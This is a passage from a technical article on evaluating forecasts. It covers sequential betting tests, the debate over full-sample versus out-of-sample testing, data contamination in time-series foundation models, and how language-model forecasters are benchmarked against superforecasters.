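where $d_t$ is the loss differential and $\lambda_t$, the size of her stake, may depend on everything that has happened so far. It must be small enough that she can never lose more than she has, so the method works best with losses that have a known upper limit.

If forecast 2 is no better than forecast 1, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so her expected final amount is at most $1, whatever rule she uses for stopping. Suppose she stops when she has $20. If she reached $20 more than 5 percent of the time, her expected final amount would exceed 0.05 × 20 = $1, which is impossible. She can therefore look after every forecast, reject the null if she ever reaches $20, and still have a false rejection rate of at most 5 percent.

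Suppose forecast 1 gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day and forecast 2 gives 80 percent. If it rains, the Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.04, so the differential is 0.21. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.25 and 0.64, so the differential is −0.39. With $\lambda = 1$, rain multiplies a bettor's money by 1.21 and a dry day multiplies it by 0.61.

| Day | Weather | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | $1.21 |
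| 2 | Rain | $1.46 |
| 3 | Dry | $0.89 |
| 4 | Rain | $1.08 |
| 5 | Rain | $1.31 |

The two forecasts are equally accurate if the true chance of rain is 65 percent, halfway between them. Her money is then multiplied by an average of 0.65 × 1.21 + 0.35 × 0.61 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true chance is 80 percent, she has about $1.71 after ten typical days and reaches $20 after a little under 60 days on average.

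Her test loses some power in exchange for this freedom. A conventional test planned in advance for exactly 56 days would detect forecast 2's advantage nearly 80 percent of the time, while the bet reaches $20 by then only about 60 percent of the time. But if the bet has not reached $20 after 56 days, she can continue it, whereas extending the conventional test would invalidate its p-value.

Bets also make it easy to correct for many rivals. If a tester bets $1 on each of 20 rivals and none is better than the benchmark, the average of the 20 resulting sums has an expected value of at most $1, however similar the rivals are. She can reject the hypothesis that none is better when the average reaches $20. If only one rival does well, however, its sum must reach nearly $400 to raise the average that far.

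Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel built e-values of this kind for comparing probability forecasts of binary events, and applied them to statistical corrections of rainfall forecasts. Their null is that forecast 2 is not expected to be better in any period, so a single stretch in which it does better could lead to a rejection. Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas test whether forecast 2 has been better on average so far, which is closer to the DM test. They also provide a confidence interval for the average difference that stays valid however often the researcher looks at it, and they applied it to baseball and weather forecasts. *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* uses related ideas to decide when there is enough evidence to choose one method and stop comparing.

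## Is holding data back better than testing on the full sample?

When a model is stable, a test on the full sample is better than holding data back for finding out whether a predictor belongs in it, because the full-sample test uses more of the data. Holding data back measures how well a forecaster would have done with the data available at the time, and it makes it harder to pass off a model that did well by chance as a good one.

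Many economists have gone further and found only out-of-sample results convincing. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee wrote in 1980 that a "sound and natural approach" to testing predictive ability had to rely mainly on out-of-sample forecasts. Researchers tended to dismiss a predictor's significance in the full sample as overfitting if the predictor failed out of sample.

### Diebold's case for the full sample

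Diebold objects to using his own test to compare models, since he designed it to compare forecasts. The test needs only two sets of forecast errors, but a researcher who builds both models herself also has their equations and every observation in the sample. He argues that she wastes information if she judges the models only by their errors over the last 40 quarters. He accepts part of the blame, because he and Mariano speculated at the end of their original paper about comparing models.

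Statisticians already had tools for comparing models on all the data. For two nested regressions with normal errors, the classical one is the F test:

$$F = \frac{(SSR_1 - SSR_2)/q}{SSR_2/(T-k)}$$

$SSR_1$ and $SSR_2$ are the sums of squared residuals of the smaller and the larger model over the full sample, $k$ is the number of coefficients in the larger model, and $q$ is the number of those missing from the smaller model. If the larger model is correct, no test of the same size that treats positive and negative coefficients alike has more power.

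Bayesians use the Bayes factor, which also covers models that are not nested. It is the probability of all the observed data under one model divided by their probability under the other. Each probability is an average over the coefficient values the researcher considered plausible beforehand. The Bayes factor is closer to a walk-forward evaluation than Diebold's contrast suggests. A model's probability for the whole sample equals its probability for the first observation, times its probability for the second given the first, and so on. The Bayes factor therefore scores a series of one-step forecasts, but it starts at the first observation and uses prior beliefs in place of a training window.

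To choose among many models, Diebold recommends Akaike's criterion (AIC) or the Schwarz criterion (SIC). For regressions with normal errors, both multiply the in-sample mean squared error by a penalty that grows with the number of coefficients:

$$\text{AIC} = e^{2k/T} \times \text{MSE}, \qquad \text{SIC} = T^{k/T} \times \text{MSE}$$

The table applies them to the earlier example of four useless predictors and 50 observations. The true model, which has no coefficients to penalise, scores 1.00 on average.

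| Penalty | Fitted model's average score | Chooses the useless predictors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | Always |
| $T/(T-k)$, as in adjusted $R^2$ | 1.00 | 42% of the time |
| AIC | 1.08 | 11% |
| SIC | 1.26 | 0.5% |

As before, the AIC score matches the fitted model's expected error on fresh data, and the researcher gets it without setting any data aside.

Forecasters can also use walk-forward evaluation to select a model, by picking the one with the lowest average error. Diebold notes that this method is **consistent**, meaning that if the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, the method will almost certainly pick it given enough data. SIC is also consistent, is easier to calculate and uses all the data. Diebold values **efficiency** more, which AIC has and walk-forward selection lacks. An efficient method finds the best approximation when none of the candidates is true, which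 he thinks is always the case.

### The out-of-sample statistic as a difference

In *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, Hansen and Timmermann show exactly what a forecaster loses by holding data back when the models are nested. Their result concerns the **Wald statistic**, a standard full-sample test that coefficients are zero. With one extra predictor and errors of constant variance, it is the square of that predictor's t-statistic.

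The simplest case is the earlier comparison between model A, which always forecasts zero, and model B, which forecasts the average of all past observations. Let $m_t$ be the average of the first $t$ observations and let $Q_t = t\,m_t^2$. Dividing $Q_t$ by the noise variance $\sigma^2$ gives $W_t$, the Wald statistic for a zero mean, calculated from those $t$ observations. If $e_t = y_t - m_{t-1}$ is model B's forecast error, then algebra gives

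$$y_t^2 - e_t^2 = Q_t - Q_{t-1} - \frac{e_t^2}{t}$$

The left side is the loss differential for period $t$. Adding up the differentials over the test period cancels every $Q$ except the last and the first:

$$\sum_{t=R+1}^{T}\left(y_t^2 - e_t^2\right) = Q_T - Q_R - \sum_{t=R+1}^{T}\frac{e_t^2}{t}$$

The final sum is close to $\sigma^2\ln(T/R)$, the cost of estimating the constant. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ and writing $\rho = R/T$ for the training share gives

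$$\text{MSE-}F \approx W_T - W_R + \log\rho$$

Hansen and Timmermann prove that the same relation holds in large samples for any two nested regressions fitted by least squares with an expanding window. For one-step forecasts with constant error variance, the last term is $q\log\rho$. In their simulations with only 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides of the equation was 0.93 to 0.98.

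The out-of-sample statistic is therefore the evidence in the full sample minus the evidence in the training window. Suppose a predictor has a t-statistic of 2.5 over 120 quarters, and the researcher trains on the first 60. If its t-statistic in those 60 quarters was 1.0, MSE-$F$ is about 6.25 − 1.00 − 0.69 = 4.56, far above the 5 percent threshold of 1.56. If it was 2.4, MSE-$F$ is about 6.25 − 5.76 − 0.69 = −0.20, and the larger model forecasts worse than the smaller one, even though the full-sample evidence for the predictor is equally strong in both cases.

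### What a longer training window costs

If the coefficient is constant, the expected evidence grows in proportion to the number of observations. Subtracting the evidence from a training window that takes up a share $\rho$ of the sample leaves a share $1-\rho$ of the expected evidence, while the standard deviation of the statistic falls only to a share $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ and falls as the training share grows.

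Raising the training share $\rho$ from 25 to 75 percent reduces $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ from 0.87 to 0.50, a fall of 42 percent. Since the signal is proportional to the sample size, Hansen and Timmermann equate this loss of power to discarding about 42 percent of the sample, or about 50 quarters in a sample of 120.

The next table, calculated from their formula, shows the chance that tests with a size of 5 percent detect a predictor whose full-sample t-statistic averages 2.5.

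| Test | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Full-sample t-test, two-sided | 71% |
| MSE-$F$, training on the first 25% | 62% |
| MSE-$F$, training on the first 50% | 54% |
| MSE-$F$, training on the first 75% | 45% |

The formula favours starting the test as early as possible, but it assumes the first training window is long enough to give sensible estimates.

Short test periods have another drawback when a researcher searches over sample splits. In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, Hansen and Timmermann (2012) found that false rejections come disproportionately from late splits, which leave little data for the test, while real predictability tends to show up most strongly with early splits.

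Diebold (2013), in *On the Wastefulness of (Pseudo-) Out-of-Sample Predictive Model Comparisons*, welcomed the Wald result as a precise version of his own intuition. He concluded that, at least in the settings it covers, pseudo-out-of-sample comparisons have a "high cost" in power and no extra benefit.

Wasting data also affects researchers who split the sample to choose a forecasting model. Diebold (2017) reports that Hirano and Wright found that models chosen by out-of-sample or split-sample methods often forecast poorly when the predictors are weak. They greatly improved both methods with **bagging**, which repeats the whole procedure on many resampled versions of the data and averages the forecasts. Averaging removes much of the luck that comes from using a single split.

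### Is a full-sample test easier to fool?

Inoue and Kilian (2002, *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*) argue that the usual defence of holding data back, that it protects against overfitting, confuses a model's fit with a test of that fit. Adding useless predictors always improves the fit, but the threshold of the F test already allows for that. They call a test unreliable only if it rejects a true null hypothesis more often than intended, and a single full-sample test with the right threshold does not.

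Searching through models makes full-sample tests unreliable, and Inoue and Kilian argue that it does the same to out-of-sample tests. After a walk-forward evaluation, a researcher knows how the model did in the test period and can try another predictor. With either kind of test, she can raise the threshold for significance to allow for the search, so the choice between them depends on their power.

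The simulations used a single slow-moving predictor and training shares from 30 to 70 percent. The two-sided full-sample test had more power than every out-of-sample test at every training share and every strength of the predictor. A one-sided t-test had even more power because, unlike the out-of-sample tests, it can use the sign that theory predicts. For example, theory predicts that an exchange rate above its equilibrium should fall.

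Their results were less clear when they allowed for a search over two candidate predictors, only one of them useful. The one-sided t-test still had the most power, but walk-forward tests were sometimes more powerful than the two-sided t-test. Inoue and Kilian nevertheless concluded that economists may have wrongly rejected many forecasting models, especially models of exchange rates, because of weak out-of-sample evidence.

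Diebold's critique appeared in 2015 with comments by Inoue, Kilian, Jonathan Wright, Andrew Patton, and Hansen and Timmermann, followed by a rejoinder. Hansen and Timmermann's theorem had strengthened the case against holding data back, but in their comment they defended the practice as a safeguard against specification searches.

They simulated 50 observations and a pool of useless predictors, and fitted every regression with exactly four predictors from the pool. A regression won if its total squared error was lower than the true model's by more than the earlier threshold of 9.49, which happens 5 percent of the time for a single regression in sample. Out of sample, the chance that at least one regression would win did not reach 5 percent until the pool had 20 predictors, which makes 4,845 regressions.

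This happens because no coefficients can fit fresh data better than those estimated on it. The coefficients from the old sample can gain more than 9.49 out of sample only if refitting the four predictors to the fresh noise would also gain more than 9.49, which happens only 5 percent of the time. The old coefficients must also match the fresh noise closely, although the two samples are independent.

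A researcher could get the same protection in sample by raising her threshold, from 9.49 to about 28 under a Bonferroni correction for 4,845 regressions. But she must count every regression that she and others have tried, and readers cannot check her count. Out of sample, estimation error worsens the forecasts of useless regressions whether or not anyone counts them. This is the strongest reason to trust an out-of-sample result over a full-sample one.

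Hansen and Timmermann concede that the protection depends on comparing out-of-sample results with standard thresholds. The Clark-West adjustment, which compensates larger models for their estimation error, restores power but weakens the protection, because it removes much of the handicap that stopped useless models from winning. Hansen and Timmermann also accept that a search over splits can defeat the test, and that the protection varies with the sample size, the size of the search and the complexity of the models. Diebold concedes that out-of-sample procedures may be harder to fool by data mining in small samples.

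### Estimation error and relationships that end

Hansen and Timmermann argue that out-of-sample evaluation is also worth keeping because it reflects the estimation error a forecaster would have faced in real time. Full-sample tests usually check only whether a coefficient is zero.

A full-sample test can address this too if the relationship is stable. Adding a predictor improves forecasts only if its t-statistic would exceed 1 on average, because estimating its coefficient adds error. To show at the 5 percent level that the average is above 1, the researcher needs a t-statistic of about 2.65 instead of the usual 1.96.

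A full-sample test can mislead a forecaster if the relationship changes. Suppose a series has an average of 0.77 for 60 quarters and zero for the next 60, with noise that has a standard deviation of 2. Over all 120 quarters, the t-statistic for a non-zero average is about 2.1, so a full-sample test will reject zero more often than not. Now suppose a walk-forward evaluation starts at quarter 60 and compares model A, which always forecasts zero, with model B, which forecasts the average of all earlier quarters. Model B keeps forecasting a positive number after the true average has fallen to zero, and its expected total squared error is higher than model A's by 5.2 times the noise variance.

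Inoue and Kilian see cases like this as a reason to prefer the full-sample test, because it detects predictability that existed for part of the sample, which the out-of-sample test may miss. That is reasonable for an economist testing a theory. But a forecaster at quarter 120 would do better with model A, and the out-of-sample result correctly favours it.

The full-sample test can also miss a relationship that changes. If a coefficient switches sign halfway through the sample but keeps the same magnitude, the two halves cancel and the test has no power. Inoue and Kilian regard this as a curiosity, because the halves must cancel exactly.

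Diebold recommends out-of-sample comparisons for studying particular periods, such as recessions, after a full-sample test has established which model is better. He sees these comparisons as a way to learn when and why a model forecasts well.

### When the two kinds of test disagree

A predictor that is significant in the full sample often fails out of sample, and this can happen by luck alone. If the coefficient is constant and the errors are normal with a known variance, the full-sample t-statistic contains all the information in the data about whether the coefficient is zero. For a given t-statistic, the out-of-sample result then depends only on how the evidence happened to be divided between the two parts of the sample. The table shows how often each result occurs with an even split, and these frequencies are the same for any true coefficient.

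| Full-sample t-statistic | MSE-$F$ significant at 5% | Larger model forecasts worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 45% | 28% |
| 2.5 | 63% | 20% |
| 3.0 | 75% | 14% |

A predictor with a t-statistic of 2.5 therefore fails the out-of-sample test more than a third of the time, even if the predictive relationship has not changed and nobody searched through many predictors to find it. One failure is weak evidence that the full-sample result was spurious. A failure is more informative if the t-statistic is large, or if the larger model's losses are concentrated after a particular date.

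Hansen and Timmermann are more suspicious of a model that forecasts well out of sample but fits poorly in sample than of the reverse, because its success is probably due to luck. They advise researchers to report both in-sample and out-of-sample results so that readers can spot such cases.

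## How can a model pre-trained on most of the public record be tested?

The only clean test of a model pre-trained on most of the public record uses outcomes that nobody knew when its training ended. Such tests are slow, so researchers also test these models on older data and try to estimate how much the models had already learned about it.

The tests described so far depend on the researcher choosing the training window. If she fits a model to quarters 1 to 80, she knows that quarter 81 was not in its training data. She loses this control with a **time-series foundation model**, a neural network that its developers have already trained on a huge collection of series from many fields. The model can forecast her series without further fitting, but its training data may already contain that series, quarter 81 included. The same problem arises if she asks a language model to forecast an election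 held before its **training cutoff**, the date of the latest material in its training data.

### Benchmarks inside the training data

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* traces the data behind 22 published models. Of the 401 data sets it identifies, only 6 percent had never been used to train any of the models. For example, the developers of Lag-Llama trained it on a set of Australian electricity demand figures, while the developers of Chronos and TimesFM tested their models on the same set. Part of that set circulates under another name with every value divided by 1,000, so a search for matching numbers would miss it. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, adds that people cannot recognise a copied column of numbers the way they can a copied paragraph.

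Even with every copy of the test series removed, information about it could still leak through other series that moved with it during the test period. In an experiment with Madrid's public transport, researchers trained one model on bus, road and train figures up to the start of the test period, and another on the same figures up to its end. Neither model trained on any metro data, but the second model's average error on the metro's passenger numbers was 43 percent lower.

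Nearly all the training series in the Madrid test were close relatives of the metro series. *Rethinking Evaluation* therefore repeats the test with a more mixed collection of 484 series, seven of them stock indices, and a small model that had to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. When the training data for the seven indices included the pandemic crash, the model's average error up to 1 May was about 190 points, compared with 217 when the data for those indices ended in December 2019. After 1 May the two versions were equally accurate. The result covers only one crash and one small model, but it shows that a few related series can affect forecast accuracy.

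The best measurement on a released model found a much smaller effect. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared Chronos forecasts for two groups of American rain gauges from the same network over the same years, 2010 to 2014. They checked day by day that the first group's records were in the Chronos training files; the second group's were not. They scored the forecasts by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the rain that fell.

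For one version of Chronos, the average score was 134.65 on gauges outside the training data and about 5 points worse on gauges inside it. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 5.65 points better on the gauges inside to 16.05 points worse, so any advantage from training on a gauge's own record was probably below 4.2 percent of the average score outside the training data. The gauges in the training data were harder to forecast. After adjusting for that, Yang and colleagues put the limit at 5.2 percent across four sizes of the model, or 5.7 percent if neighbouring gauges are treated as related.

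They also planted copies of series in training data and continued training the models. Most of the models needed between 8 and 80 repetitions before they forecast a planted series measurably better, and one family never improved measurably. They estimated that the original Chronos training had used each day of the rain records only about once.

This is consistent with the Madrid result. The gauges outside the training data had neighbours inside it, so the comparison measures only what a gauge's own record adds to the indirect leak from its neighbours. Rain is also hard to memorise, since about 73 percent of the days were dry. A popular benchmark series held in several archives may have appeared in the training data many more times than a rain gauge's record.

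Another approach is to detect contamination without measuring its effect. *TSFMAudit* (2026) trains a model briefly on a data set and checks whether the model adapts to it unusually easily. The paper covers six models and 187 data sets. Yang and colleagues tried a similar signal on the rain gauges, but it did not distinguish the two groups.

### Scoring only new data

A researcher can avoid contamination by testing only on data from after the models' release. But she cannot measure it by comparing scores on old and new data, because the new data may be easier to forecast. For example, rainfall after June 2024 was easier for Chronos to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, and the difference was about twice the gap between the two groups of gauges.

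*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* compares 13 forecasting methods on data from 2026, recorded after every model in the test had been released. Pre-trained models won in five of seven groups of series. On Danish electricity data, the classical Theta method ranked first, though several pre-trained models were statistically indistinguishable from it. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from the seasonal naive forecast.

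The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the error was 28 percent below that of the best classical method. Page views up to 2023 make up most of the training data for TimesFM. When the pre-trained models were ranked on the same series, the TimesFM models placed 0.53 positions better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 better elsewhere. A later test period therefore rules out memorised outcomes but not familiarity with a type of series. That familiarity is a real advantage in forecasting page views, but results that benefit from it are a poor guide to how well a model will forecast hospital admissions. The effect is modest, and the test used only one forecast origin per group.

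Live benchmarks repeat the exercise continuously. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that collects energy forecasts before the outcomes exist. A round on German electricity load, for example, opens at 08:00 and closes at 08:14, a minute before the next quarter-hourly figure. The platform's first results, for 2025, are less strict because it simulated the year afterwards, although it entered each model only from its release date.

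The platform ranks models with Elo ratings, as used in chess, which rise when a model beats a rival in a shared round. Chronos-2 came first with 1289 and TiRex second with 1270, against 922 for the seasonal naive forecast. The intervals around the top ratings, roughly ±80 to ±100, overlap. The platform calculates them by shuffling the order of the same rounds, so they are not ordinary confidence intervals. They show how much a rating depends on that order, not how much the results might have differed in another year.

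*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covered more fields, including weather, river flow, finance and web traffic, and reported that models ranked very differently on live data than on fixed benchmarks. Chronos-2 ranks first for probabilistic forecasts on three fixed benchmarks, but on the live data it and TimesFM fell towards the bottom, and Moirai-2 came first.

That reversal needs more evidence, because it rests on one month and ten data sets. TimesFM and Chronos-2 were the two best models on squared error, yet TimesFM ranked below a classical ARIMA model on forecasts of the range of outcomes. In *A Later Test Set*, both families were among the best at the same task. One possible explanation is that the benchmark treats a single-number forecast as certain, which would lower a model's score if the software failed to pass on its full range. Wen and colleagues also report weekly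 rankings on the same measure in which Chronos-2, TimesFM and two other models take turns in the lead, which is hard to reconcile with their overall result.

### Asking language models about the past

Researchers who use language models as forecasters usually ask for the probability of an event, such as a central bank raising interest rates by June. They often backtest the models by asking questions as of a past date, so they can score the answers immediately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the outcomes can reach the model.

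The most obvious route for leakage is training data, and a model's stated cutoff does not reliably rule it out. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing of later events. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They could not be sure this was a leak, because in October the press had already discussed a possible meeting. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, and may train on newer material after the main training run, so the release date is a safer limit.

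Search can also leak later information, either through a date filter that lets in later pages, as in the earlier example, or through a newer search engine's ranking of old pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages about US politics, although few people connected the date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 takes a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", and keeps it because its outcome is known. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer anyone could have confirmed by 2025 is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one data set and 10 percent in another allowed this kind of deduction. They propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time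 of the test.

Questions written afterwards from news stories have a similar flaw, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Nobody would have asked beforehand whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, but one data set includes that question. Even weak classifiers could answer over 80 percent of that set's yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting shortcuts in them.

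Some claims based on backtests have not held up. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews several, including one about a language model that had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 old questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The model's lead depended on a statistical adjustment to its probabilities that was not applied to the crowd's. Without it, the model scored 0.0999. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

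### Can anyone measure the leak?

A common check compares a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its cutoff, and treats a drop as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried the check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. This is probably because a model's knowledge becomes more out of date as time passes after its cutoff, which produces the same pattern as a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot distinguish stale knowledge from leakage.

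A partial leak is worth more than one might expect. Suppose a model would honestly give an event a probability $p$, and leaked information moves it a share $w$ of the way to the outcome $y$. Its remaining error is $(1-w)(p-y)$, so its Brier score is

$$(1-w)^2(p-y)^2$$

If a model forecasts 40 percent without leaked information and the event happens, its Brier score is 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. Knowing the answer would bring it to 0. Leaks improve scores most on events that surprised people, so the share of contaminated questions is a poor measure of how much leakage distorts the results.

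Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to estimate the inflation. The first is to look for a sudden jump in error at the model's cutoff, since its knowledge should go stale gradually while memorised answers stop there. The second is to compare the model with another whose cutoff is earlier than all the questions. If the tested model's average loss is 0.05 higher on questions after its cutoff than on those before, and the other model's loss rises by 0.03 over the same questions, the estimated inflation is 0.02. The second method works only if both models' knowledge goes stale at the same rate.

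They tested leading models and found one clear sign of a leak at a cutoff. In five others that had looked suspicious on the simple check, they found no significant leak at the dates they tested. They could have missed a small leak, especially if the outcomes were nearly certain before the cutoff, because the jump would then be small.

### ForecastBench

Live benchmarks for language models avoid these problems by using questions about future events. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the best known, ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions with no known answers at the time of submission. They compared language models with the general public and with **superforecasters**, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests.

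A round now has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the other half, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date, by filling in templates with published data. New rounds open every two weeks. The organisers start scoring answers after 14 days, and a system enters the main ranking after 50 days.

Different systems answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price $m$ on the day the forecasts were due:

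$$a = (p-y)^2 - (m-y)^2$$

A negative average $a$ means the forecaster beat the market. The ranking converts $a$ into an index, $100\,(1-\sqrt{C+a})$, where $C$ is the market's own average Brier score. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets an index of about 50.

In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed every model. On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. In a test of equal accuracy, the best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and those from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. As explained earlier, non-significant results like these do not establish parity, and the institute sets no margin for an equivalence test. But 17 systems also ranked above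 the superforecasters on a preliminary list that covers only the data questions.

The market questions are harder to interpret because each one shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying that price. The table shows the index for market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index |
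|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| The benchmark's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |

The benchmark's own models would have done better by repeating the number they were given. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the due date and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none significantly better and 442 significantly worse. Cassi AI and the superforecasters each beat the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Testing those two separately is reasonable because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

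Comparisons of the index between dates are also unreliable. The superforecasters made all their forecasts on one day in July 2024, but their index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the market's average score $C$ rose as more questions resolved.

The newest live result comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, where professionals and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean a tie.

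| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap between the professionals and the bots has a p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Because the professionals and bots forecast the same questions, this comparison is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's comparison with 2024, and the two comparisons agree.

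### What live tests cost

The first drawback is the wait for results. The Forecasting Research Institute found that it needs about 50 days of results to rank a system reliably, and a newer model may be out by then. The wait also encourages testers to use questions that resolve quickly, which are not always the ones people care about. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, criticises questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings.

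Systems that enter at different times also face different questions. *TS-Arena* compares two models only on rounds that both entered. ForecastBench cannot do this for its main comparison because the superforecasters and the newest models have no questions in common, so it relies on the difficulty adjustment. Dominus found that the average forecaster's score relative to the market improves on questions the market finds hard, which could bias the adjustment in favour of forecasters who face more of them. For the superforecasters' questions, the effect was only 0.0006, against a lead of 0.0173.

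The most serious cost is that there are fewer independent outcomes than questions. The superforecasters' market score rests on 57 resolved questions. Even a large set can contain little information if one event decides many answers. If the loss differentials of $n$ questions all have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 500 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 19, and no number of extra questions could raise it above 20. Dominus's p-values come from resampling questions one at a time, which treats them as independent, so they are probably too small.

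A ranking can also favor gamblers when the outcomes of many questions are correlated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2024 answering many questions about 2025 that depend on who wins the US presidential election. Suppose the election result determines the answers to 100 questions and each candidate has an even chance. An honest forecaster answers 50 percent to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain scores 0 or 1, so her expected score is 0.5, twice as bad. But half the time she tops the ranking. If many systems enter and a few gamble, the top-ranked system is likely to be a gambler.

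Researchers can reduce the errors caused by related outcomes by resampling whole groups of them instead of single questions, as Yang and colleagues did with neighbouring rain gauges. They can also average the differentials within each round and test those averages, as in the earlier example of marketplace customers. To counter gambling, Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecast origin, so that no single election affects them all. A benchmark with a new round every two weeks will eventually cover such periods, but most of the same news still affects rounds a few weeks apart.

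The simplest way to fix the comparison with people is to collect new forecasts from them. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, more than two years after the first.
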